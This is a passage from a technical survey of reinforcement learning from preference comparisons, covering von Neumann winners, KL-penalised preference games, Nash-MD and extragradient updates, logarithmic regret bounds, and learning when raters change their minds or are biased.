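A score for the whole trajectory generated the comparisons, so a hidden reward did exist, though not one that adds up over steps. This result is therefore not evidence about preferences without a reward. The baseline's reward model scored each step separately and could not represent the cap. A reward model for whole trajectories might have done much better.

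Swamy and colleagues also tested SPO on tasks with ordinary rewards. It learned at least as efficiently as the baseline, although this setting should favour a reward model. When they flipped some of the simulated raters' answers at random, SPO could tolerate an error rate about 0.1 higher on average before its performance fell to the baseline's level. It still worked with 30% of answers flipped, a rate at which two independent raters would disagree 42% of the time. No human raters took part in the experiments.

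### Comparisons and computing time

The table gives the bounds for a duality gap of $\varepsilon$, again without constants and logarithmic factors, apart from the logarithms shown.

| Method | What raters may judge | Bound | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two learners, finite states | Final states | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons | Efficient |
| Wang and colleagues, two learners, linear environment | Final states | $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$ comparisons | Efficient |
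| Wang and colleagues, optimistic likelihood | Whole trajectories | $(d_P\ln N_P + d_M\ln N_M)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds | Search over all policies and candidate models |
| Swamy and colleagues, list of $N$ policies | Whole trajectories | $N\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons | Efficient only for small $N$ |
| Swamy and colleagues, update at every history | Whole trajectories | $H^2\ln A/\varepsilon^2$ iterations with exact win rates | Grows with the number of histories |

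An algorithm is efficient if its computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The two-learner method is efficient because each learner can update its policy state by state. The optimistic method needs few comparisons when preferences are simple, but its first two steps search over all policies, including those that depend on the past, and Wang and colleagues give no fast way to do this. They describe the algorithm of Chen and colleagues as computationally inefficient in general, even with few states and actions. The practical version of SPO avoids the search by using neural networks and standard training algorithms, but the theorems do not cover this version.

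Wang and colleagues leave open whether one can find a von Neumann winner by solving a standard single-player problem. SPO comes close, since it has only one learner, but its reward changes in every round. At the start, the learner can't use the fixed score described earlier, a trajectory's chance of beating the von Neumann winner, because it doesn't yet know that winner.

### Lower bounds

The lower bound for observed rewards carries over to general preferences. In the earlier construction, where trajectories earn 1 or 0 and a coin toss settles ties, the probability that one policy beats another is 1/2 plus half the difference in their values, so the duality gap of $\pi$ is $V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\pi}$. An algorithm that finds an approximate von Neumann winner for every preference table therefore finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in this special case. With $S$ states at each step, the algorithm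 needs at least on the order of $HSA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

In the example with 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and a gap of 0.1, the lower bound is 10,000 and the upper bound for final-state preferences is 2.5 million. The upper bound is larger by a factor of $H^2S$, which may be due more to the algorithm for changing rewards than to any difficulty with cyclic preferences. In the one-step case with $N$ options, the same argument gives a lower bound of $N/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the self-play bound up to a logarithmic factor. So finding a von Neumann winner among a modest number of options is barely harder than finding the best option from observed rewards.

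Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which they say shows that their algorithm is near-optimal in the linear setting. The bound applies to their own regret measure, so it does not establish how many comparisons are needed to reach a small duality gap.

Recent work has focused on games that penalize departures from a reference policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses a KL-penalized game to look for an approximate von Neumann winner. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) studies whether penalties other than KL also allow regret that grows only like a power of $\ln K$, and describes the existing theory of such fast rates as "overwhelmingly KL-centric". Without a penalty, no algorithm can achieve these rates on every problem. Regret that small against the strongest opponent would give a gap of $\varepsilon$ after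 about $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, but the lower bound requires $1/\varepsilon^2$.

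## What changes when the policy is held close to a reference policy?

Engineers who train language models from comparisons usually start from a model that already writes sensible text, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the learner for departing from it while maximising a fitted reward or a win probability. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: estimates of people's preferences may be more accurate for responses like those the reference policy produces, and staying close to a policy known to be safe may be important. The penalty makes the best policy unique and easier to learn, but that policy no longer has the highest value, nor is it a von Neumann winner.

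The usual penalty is the KL divergence. In the one-step case, where a policy gives a single response $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $\pi$ ever gives a response that the reference policy never gives.

### The best policy under a hidden reward

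With a hidden reward $r$ and a penalty of weight $\beta$, the learner maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the maximum, define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy,

$$\pi^\star_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^\star_\beta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective makes the reference policy cancel:

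$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^\star_\beta$, so $\pi^\star_\beta$ is the only optimal policy. A constant added to every reward cancels against $Z$, so comparisons with a known link function still determine $\pi^\star_\beta$.

With several steps, the same rule applies to actions. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) states that the optimal policy reweights the reference probability of each action by $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward from that point on, minus later penalties. Reweighting whole trajectories by their rewards would be wrong when chance affects outcomes. If the coffee robot's reference policy picks each route half the time and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy takes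 the corridor with probability $e^{1.6}/(e^{1.6}+e) \approx 0.65$. Reweighting trajectories would give 0.69, but it would also raise the chance that the corridor is clear from 80% to 97%, and the robot can't change that chance.

### What regularised regret hides

Regularised regret measures the shortfall in the penalised objective:

$$R_\beta(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J(\pi^\star_\beta) - J(\pi_k)\big) = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi^\star_\beta).$$

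Regularised regret compares a learner with the penalised optimum, which can earn much less reward than the best policy. Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The penalised optimum gives the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\beta})$, which is 27% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.005% at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 1$, a learner that plays this optimum has no regularised regret but loses an average of 0.27 units of reward per round, while one that always gives the better response has regularised regret of 0.31 per round.

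A small $\beta$ may not be enough if the reference policy rarely gives the best response. Suppose it does so with probability one in a million, and every other response is worth 1 unit less. The optimal policy under the penalty then gives the best response only 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, but 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$.

A bound on regularised regret does imply something about ordinary regret. Let $\pi^\circ$ be a policy with the highest value. Since $J(\pi^\circ)$ is at most $J(\pi^\star_\beta)$, rearranging the definitions gives

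$$V^{\pi^\circ} - V^{\pi} \;\le\; \big(J(\pi^\star_\beta) - J(\pi)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If $\pi^\circ$ always gives one response, and the reference policy gives that response with probability $p$, the last term is $\beta\ln(1/p)$. This term can be large for long texts, because their probabilities can be extremely small. If $p = e^{-100}$, the term is $100\beta$, so $\beta$ must be at most 0.001 for the term to be at most 0.1.

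### The penalised preference game

For general preferences, Munos and colleagues apply the penalty to both players in the game in which each tries to be preferred:

$$J_\beta(\pi, \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Nash learning from human feedback is the search for an equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. This game can have many equilibria, for instance when two responses are identical, but with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy it has exactly one, in which both players use the same policy.

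The equilibrium policy is unique. By a standard property of zero-sum games, if $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are both equilibrium policies, each is a best reply to the other as well as to itself, so both maximise $J_\beta(\,\cdot\, \pi_b)$. This function is a win probability, which is linear in the policy, minus a strictly convex penalty. A mixture of two different maximisers would therefore do better than either, which is impossible, so $\pi_a = \pi_b$.

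The equilibrium is its own best reply, and a best reply is a penalised optimum whose reward is the chance of winning. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the resulting condition in terms of log-probabilities. In terms of probabilities, it is

$$\pi^\star_\beta(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^\star_\beta)/\beta\big).$$

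Identical responses therefore keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. The table shows the solution to this equation for a uniform reference policy and the earlier cyclic matrix, where A beats B 90% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Ordinary duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
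| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| No penalty | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |

At $\beta = 1$ the equilibrium favours A, although the von Neumann winner plays C two-thirds of the time.

The penalised duality gap, $G_\beta(\pi)$, replaces the win probability in the ordinary duality gap with $J_\beta$, and it is zero in every penalised row. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines both gaps. If $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response, they satisfy

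$$\mathrm{DGap}(\pi,\pi) \le G_\beta(\pi) + 2\beta\ln(1/p_{\min}), \qquad G_\beta(\pi) \le \mathrm{DGap}(\pi,\pi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first inequality holds because the strongest opponent in the ordinary game can be a single response, whose penalty in the penalised game is at most $\beta\ln(1/p_{\min})$. The second holds because removing the penalties can reduce an opponent's advantage by at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is then counted twice.

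### Why regret can grow logarithmically

Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a small error in the estimated rewards can make the learner choose the wrong response outright, and the loss can be as large as the error. The penalty limits the effect of a small error to a slight shift in the response probabilities. This shift lowers the objective very little because the objective is flat at its maximum.

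In the example with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, suppose the learner estimates the difference in reward as 1.1 instead of 1. It gives the better response with probability 0.750 instead of 0.731, and its shortfall is 0.00095. If the estimate is 1.2, the shortfall is 0.0037, about four times as much for twice the error. In general, if $e(y)$ is the error in the reward of $y$, the shortfall is approximately

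$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big(e(y)\big)}{2\beta}.$$

The earlier proof for linear rewards added up the uncertainties $u_k$, whose sum can grow like $\sqrt{K}$. In the penalised problem, the shortfall in round $k$ is only about $u_k^2/\beta$, and the sum of these squares grows logarithmically.

Zhao and colleagues prove a regularised regret bound of

$$\frac{d\,\ln(NK)}{\beta}$$

for the one-step case, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ is their eluder dimension. (They and several of the papers below write η for $1/\beta$, which is unrelated to the scale of the Bradley-Terry model.) Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true reward function must be among the candidates. In each round, their algorithm fits the reward by least squares, adds a bonus to responses it is uncertain about, and reweights the reference policy by the result.

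The exact shortfall depends on the errors under a policy somewhere between the learner's policy and the optimum, and the learner has no data from that policy. The proof uses the bonus to solve this problem. If the bonus makes every estimated reward too high, the squared error is largest under the policy the learner plays, so the learner's own data are enough to reduce it.

For $H$ steps, the bound gains a factor of $H^2$, and $d$ becomes a sum over steps. The candidate value functions must also satisfy Bellman completeness, which means that applying a Bellman backup to any candidate gives another candidate.

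This work uses noisy numerical rewards as feedback, not comparisons. Zhao and colleagues say known techniques readily extend the results to comparisons, but they do not carry out the extension.

The logarithmic bound is not always the smaller one. Leaving out logarithms, it beats $\sqrt{dK}$ only after about $d/\beta^2$ rounds, which is $10{,}000\,d$ at $\beta = 0.01$. It also doesn't make the unpenalised problem easier. The bound implies that about $d\ln N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ rounds are enough for a penalised shortfall of $\varepsilon$. To bring the ordinary shortfall down to about $\varepsilon$ as well, the inequality above calls for a β of about $\varepsilon/\ln(1/p)$, and the number of rounds becomes

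$$\frac{d\,\ln N\,\ln(1/p)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as the bounds without a penalty.

### Logarithmic regret from comparisons

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtain logarithmic regret from comparisons, even under general preferences. Their algorithm adds no bonus for uncertain responses. In each round it does the following:

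1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and ask a rater which is better.
2. Fit the table of win probabilities to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Make the equilibrium of the penalised game for the fitted table the next policy.

This would be risky without a penalty, because the learner might never try a good response that it had underestimated. Here the equilibrium is always the reference policy reweighted by $e^{f(y)/\beta}$ for some scores $f(y)$ between 0 and 1. No response can therefore be more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely under the equilibrium as under the reference policy, and comparisons with responses from the reference policy eventually cover everything that matters. The regret bound is

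$$e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\ln(NK),$$

where $N$ and $d$ now describe the candidate preference tables. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. Wu and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for the Bradley-Terry model too. With a fixed dataset that covers the optimal policy, they need only about $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons. According to them, the best earlier results for general preferences were of order $\sqrt{K}$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$.

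Their regret counts only the first policy in each comparison. The second response always comes from the reference policy, whose shortfall stays the same. If users see both responses and regret counts both, regret grows linearly unless the reference policy is already the equilibrium.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* shows that squared errors arise with any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and not only with the KL penalty. A simplified argument for the KL penalty goes as follows. Let $\hat\pi$ be the equilibrium of the estimated game, let $\tilde\pi$ be its strongest opponent in the true game, and let $X$ be the margin by which $\hat\pi$ falls below ½ against that opponent. Suppose the estimated win probability of $\hat\pi$ against each response is wrong by at most $e$.

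According to the estimates, $\hat\pi$ does not lose to $\tilde\pi$, so $X$ is at most the estimation error for this pair. But every estimated table gives $\hat\pi$ exactly ½ against itself, so the error must be small if $\tilde\pi$ is close to $\hat\pi$. Writing $D$ for the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, we have $X \le eD$. The penalty also makes it costly for an opponent to differ from $\hat\pi$, and its curvature implies that $X \ge \beta D^2/2$. Combining the two inequalities gives

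$$X \le \frac{2e^2}{\beta}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.002, compared with 0.01 from the argument without a penalty. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is 0.02, so the penalty doesn't help.

The paper applies this to preferences of the form

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\phi(y)^\top \Theta\, \phi(y')\big).$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is a list of $d$ known features of a response, and Θ is an unknown matrix of rank at most $2r$. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the expression in brackets, so that the two probabilities sum to one, but cycles are possible. The paper also assumes that the available responses cover the space of features, as measured by a constant $C_{\min} > 0$. The greedy algorithm's regret is then at most the smaller of

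$$\frac{d^4(\ln K)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d^2\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}.$$

The exponential factor in $1/\beta$ disappears only because of the coverage assumption. For $d = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $C_{\min} = 0.1$, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one after roughly 10 million rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

When there are many features but the rank is low, the paper's algorithm instead explores for $m$ rounds and then keeps the resulting policy. The squared error after exploration is about $r/m$, so the total regret is about $m + Kr/(\beta m)$, apart from factors of $C_{\min}$. Choosing the best $m$ gives regret of about $\sqrt{rK/\beta}$. A bound that uses the error instead of its square grows like $r^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, the same dependence on $K$ as in the earlier calculation for exploring first. The paper proves both bounds, with extra factors of $C_{\min}^{-2}$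 and $C_{\min}^{-4/3}$.

### When the reference policy is not enough for exploration

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ is a real weakness of some algorithms. They study INPO, a method for language models that draws responses from its current policy and updates the policy directly from the comparisons. They construct a problem in which the duality gap stays above a constant for all $K$ rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as

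$$4n(K+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples per round. With $\delta = ½$ and $\beta = 0.01$, this allows about 9 billion samples without progress. At $\beta = 0.1$ it allows fewer than two, so the result matters only for weak penalties.

INPO can fail because the policies it samples from too rarely produce responses that would expose the learner's weaknesses. ENPO addresses this by training a separate explorer policy to find opponents that the data cover poorly. Raters then compare the explorer's responses with those of earlier policies. A further term in the update makes the learner's own recent responses more likely, which keeps exploration from destabilising training. ENPO removes the exponential dependence without fitting a preference model or solving a game in each round. A variant called BENPO achieves logarithmic regret, but its theory assumes that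 additional optimisation steps can be carried out.

These results assume a finite set of policies that includes the reference policy and the equilibrium. The set must also contain the exact result of each ideal update, unless the current policy is already close to the equilibrium. Nan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a practical version, which replaces the search for an explorer with a simpler surrogate. This version consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with, using the same amount of compute.

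### When no candidate is exactly right

The bounds so far assume that the true reward or preference table is among the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, for learners that observe numerical rewards. In the one-step case, they assume only that some candidate is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. The benchmark is still the penalised optimum for the true reward.

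Even a learner that has found this closest candidate may fall short by up to $\zeta^2/(2\beta)$ per round, by the same reasoning about squared errors. This shortfall can recur every round, so regret may not stay logarithmic. With $\zeta = \beta = 0.1$, it could reach 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. Hong and colleagues give regret bounds that include explicit terms for this error and reduce to those of Zhao and colleagues when $\zeta$ is zero. Their main algorithms require $\zeta$ in advance to set the exploration bonus.

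When there are several steps, the candidates at each step must come within ζ of the value the learner computes by working backwards from its estimate for the next step. The multi-step theorem also assumes that the learner's confidence intervals are valid and that its uncertainty shrinks suitably, without proving this for a particular class of functions.

### Why the latest policy can keep circling

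Without a penalty, the self-play guarantees apply only to the average of all past policies. Storing that average takes a lot of memory for large language models, so it would be better if the latest policy converged.

In rock-paper-scissors, the von Neumann winner plays each move with probability 1/3. The standard multiplicative update with step size λ is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,e^{\lambda P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

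Suppose the policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Counting a tie as half a win, paper wins 62.5% of the time and scissors 37.5%, so the update makes paper more likely. Once paper is common, scissors does better, and once scissors is common, rock does better again.

The policy never gets closer to the equilibrium along the way. Writing $u$ for the uniform policy, the update changes the distance $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,\pi_t)$ by

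$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\lambda P(y \succ \pi_t)}\big] - \lambda P(u \succ \pi_t).$$

The second term is λ/2, because the uniform policy ties with every policy. By Jensen's inequality, the first term is at least $\lambda P(\pi_t \succ \pi_t)$, which is also λ/2. The distance therefore never falls, and rises whenever the policy is not uniform. The average policy can still converge, because the policy overweights rock, paper and scissors in turn, and these excesses cancel over a cycle. For exact convergence, the step size has to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

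### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD to make the latest policy converge to the penalised equilibrium. Each update has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities: $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\lambda\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\lambda\beta}$.
2. Compute each response's chance of beating this mixture, $P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)$.
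3. Reweight the mixture by the result: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\lambda P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$.

In rock-paper-scissors with the same starting policy, a uniform reference policy, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, mixing changes the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.483, 0.259 and 0.259. Paper beats this mixture 61.2% of the time and scissors beats it 38.8% of the time, so reweighting gives 0.481, 0.288 and 0.231. The distance from the equilibrium falls from 0.057 to 0.049, whereas the update without a penalty would have raised it to 0.061. The uniform policy is the equilibrium here for every $\beta$, but in other games the penalty also moves the point to which the policy converges.

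To prove convergence, let $D_t = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta \,\|\, \pi_t)$. The mixing step gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta\,\|\,\tilde\pi_t) \le (1-\lambda\beta)D_t + \lambda\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

and the reweighting step adds at most $\lambda\big[½ - P(\pi^\star_\beta \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big] + 2\lambda^2$. The two brackets combine into $\lambda\big[½ - J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta, \tilde\pi_t)\big]$. This cannot be positive, because the equilibrium policy never loses the penalised game. What remains is

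$$D_{t+1} \le (1-\lambda\beta)D_t + 2\lambda^2.$$

With a fixed step size, the distance settles at no more than $2\lambda/\beta$. With the decreasing step size $\lambda_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, induction gives

$$D_T \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, the bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. For $\beta = 0.008$, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, the same guarantee takes about 12.5 million updates. The bound does not depend on the number of responses or on how unlikely they are under the reference policy.

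The version for language models differs from the theorem in two ways. It mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time rather than mixing their distributions over whole texts, and it takes a single gradient step instead of solving for the next policy exactly.

Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. A version with a mixing weight of 0.125 beat a model trained on a fitted reward 59.8% of the time, one trained by plain self-play 59.2% of the time, and one trained only against the initial policy 83.7% of the time. The model trained only against the initial policy also did worse against that policy, winning 94.3% of comparisons while the mixed version won 98.2%, so its poor result can't be due only to training against the wrong opponent. Munos and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not as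 evidence that their approach is better, partly because the methods used different learned models of human preferences.

### Faster convergence

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that the latest policy converges linearly to the penalised equilibrium, so the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from a von Neumann winner. To avoid this trade-off, the method solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. In the cyclic matrix with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform starting reference, the KL distance from the von Neumann winner is 0.231 at the start, 0.116 after the first game and 0.072 after the second. The sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game even if $\beta$ stays fixed, but the learner eventually loses the protection of staying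 close to the initial policy.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* applies the extragradient method to Nash learning. Each update takes a trial step, then returns to the current policy and takes the real step using win probabilities against the trial policy, so it accounts for how the opponent is about to change. In rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.5, each update moves a policy near the equilibrium about 1% closer to it, even without a penalty, while the plain multiplicative update moves it about 1% further away.

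Horwitz and colleagues prove that with exact win probabilities and a penalty, the latest extragradient policy converges at a rate of

$$(1-\lambda\mu)^t.$$

Their games can give extra weight to bad outcomes instead of averaging over all outcomes, and μ is β minus a correction for this sensitivity to risk. In the ordinary game, with $\lambda\beta = 0.05$, about 90 updates reduce the distance to the equilibrium a hundredfold. If the learner estimates the win probabilities from samples, the policy converges only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the estimation error.

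*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the latest policy in Online IPO converges with high probability. The result applies when the policy is defined by adjustable parameters, as in a neural network, instead of a separate probability for every response.

These rates are measured in updates, not comparisons. Nan and colleagues point out that most convergence results treat the preference table as fixed and known. When it is unknown, each update also determines which responses the raters see next, so a method that converges in 90 updates may still need very many comparisons to estimate the win probabilities those updates use.

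## What can be guaranteed when raters disagree or change their minds?

The methods for general preferences allow cycles, but they assume that the comparison probabilities stay the same while the learner collects data. Users' tastes can change from week to week. Even stable answers can mislead if the raters are biased, or if they want different things and the learner pools their answers.

### Preferences that change between episodes

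Tsuchiya and colleagues prove regret bounds for preferences that may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as long as the changes do not depend on what the learner does. Their learner compares two of $N$ options at each state, and the pair may affect the next state. An option's loss is 1 minus its Borda score (its average win probability), and a step's loss is the average of the losses of the two options shown.

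The Borda winner suits this setting because it exists for every preference table, whereas a Condorcet winner may not exist in some episodes and may differ across others. The Borda score is also linear in the win probabilities, so an option's average score over many episodes equals its score in the averaged table.

Regret is measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight, so a learner can have small regret without keeping up with changes in preferences. Suppose there are two options, and the first beats the second 80% of the time in the first half of the episodes and 20% of the time in the second half. Each option has an average Borda score of 0.5, counting a comparison with itself as a 50% chance of winning, so a learner that always shows the first option has no regret. A learner that switched options at the halfway point would have scored 0.65 throughout.

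### Turning comparisons into losses

The learner never observes Borda scores, so it estimates them by sometimes filling both places with options drawn uniformly at random. If the option in first place loses, the learner records a loss of $N$ for it. All other recorded losses for that comparison are zero. In the earlier cyclic matrix with three options, A is in first place a third of the time and then loses with probability 0.4. Its recorded loss averages 3 × ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.4, which is correct. A single random comparison thus gives an unbiased estimate for every option, though a noisy one when there are many options.

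With several states, the learner must also correct for how often it reaches each one, so it divides the recorded loss by the probability of reaching the state and making a random comparison there. This produces very large estimates at states it seldom visits. Tsuchiya and colleagues deal with this by allowing only policies that make a random comparison with probability $\rho$ at every state they reach. Estimates at rarely visited states are still noisy, but each state adds to the total loss only in proportion to how often the policy visits it, and the two effects cancel.

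Algorithms for the one-step case can draw the two options independently from the learner's current distribution, but that fails here because the pair affects the next state. For example, suppose a policy shows either two copies of option 1 or two copies of option 2, with equal probability. It never shows options 1 and 2 together, but independent draws would pair them half the time and could lead to different states.

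The estimated losses go to a standard online algorithm called follow-the-regularised-leader. Before each episode, it sets the probability of reaching each state and showing each pair there. The expected loss is linear in these probabilities, and the algorithm chooses them to minimise the total estimated loss so far plus a penalty that keeps them spread out.

### Why regret grows like $K^{2/3}$

Without constants and logarithms, the regret after $K$ episodes is at most

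$$\frac{H}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda SNK}{\rho} + \rho H^2K,$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size and $S$ counts a state separately for each step. The first two terms are the cost of learning from noisy estimates, and the best $\lambda$ makes them about $\sqrt{HSNK/\rho}$. The third is the cost of the random comparisons. The learner makes about $\rho H$ of them per episode, and each can lead to states that cost up to $H$ more. Fewer random comparisons make the estimates noisier, and more of them waste episodes. The best compromise has $\rho$ shrinking like $K^{-1/3}$, which gives a regret of order

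$$(H^3SN)^{1/3}K^{2/3}.$$

Reducing the average shortfall to ε therefore takes about $H^3SN/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. With 5 steps, 10 states at each step and 5 options, it takes 250,000 episodes to reach a shortfall of 0.5 per episode, out of a possible 5, and 2 million to reach 0.25.

A small example shows why the random comparisons are necessary. Suppose options X and Y tie, X beats a bad option Z 90% of the time, and Y beats Z 80% of the time. X is the Borda winner, but the learner can't discover this by comparing X with Y. It has to compare them with Z, which it would otherwise avoid. Each round with Z adds regret but makes the estimated scores more accurate. The same trade-off gave regret of order $K^{2/3}$ in the earlier calculation for exploring first.

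The 2/3 exponent on $K$ arises even when preferences stay fixed. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound of order $d^{2/3}K^{2/3}$ in this setting for a one-step problem with $d$ features. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) had shown that $N^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate when preferences between $N$ unrelated options may change. It also gives a much smaller regret of about $(N/\Delta^2)\ln K$ for an intermediate setting in which the gap $\Delta$ stays fixed.

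The choice of benchmark matters more. Dudík and colleagues define regret by comparing the learner with the best reply to its own play. In the one-step case, two competing bandit algorithms achieve $\sqrt{K}$ regret under this definition, even if the preferences change. When we add their two guarantees, the rewards they won from each other cancel in every round, whatever the preference table was. Each algorithm only needs data on how options do against the opponents it meets, so neither has to seek out Z.

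Tsuchiya and colleagues also prove that their rate is the best possible, up to a logarithmic factor, when there are at least 3 steps, 5 options and $2H$ states. They construct a decision process in which comparing good options gives no information about which is best, and showing a bad option sends the learner to states with higher losses for the rest of the episode. Each informative comparison therefore adds about $H$ to the regret instead of a constant. If the pair of options shown did not affect the next state, the rate would be smaller by a factor of $H^{1/3}$.

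When the learner does not know the transition probabilities, the bound becomes

$$(H^3SN)^{1/3}K^{2/3} + HSN\sqrt{K} + HS^4N^2.$$

The paper describes the added terms as lower-order, which is true for very large $K$. In the example, however, the last term is about 780 million. Since no learner can lose more than 5 per episode, the bound is uninformative until about 160 million episodes.

The algorithm also has to solve an optimisation problem over all states before every episode. A second algorithm updates each state separately with a simple formula and ran faster in small experiments, but its leading term is larger by a factor of $H^{1/3}N^{2/3}$. In the example, that factor is 5, which means 125 times as many episodes for the same average shortfall. Both algorithms need raters to compare two options at a single state. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave open the problem of raters comparing whole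 trajectories when their preferences change.

### Several imperfect sources and one true reward

Disagreement may also be error. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, a true reward exists, but the learner hears only from $M$ sources that may misjudge it, such as annotators or automated graders. In each episode, every source compares the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Let $p_k^*$ be the probability that a perfect rater would prefer the learner's trajectory in episode $k$, and $p_k^m$ the probability that source $m$ does. The measure of imperfection is a number ω that caps each source's total deviation:

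$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k^m - p_k^*| \le \omega.$$

The benchmark is the policy with the highest true win probability against the reference policy, and regret is measured in win probability. When chance affects outcomes, the benchmark policy may not have the highest value.

If the learner knows the transition probabilities and the reward is linear in $d$ features, the regret is at most about

$$d\left(\sqrt{K/M} + \omega\right).$$

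Averaging $M$ independent verdicts reduces random noise, so the first term shrinks as the number of sources grows, but it does not reduce a bias that the sources share. With 10,000 episodes and 4 sources, the first term is $50d$, and a constant bias of half a percentage point makes the second term just as large. With 100 sources, a bias of a tenth of a percentage point makes the two terms equal.

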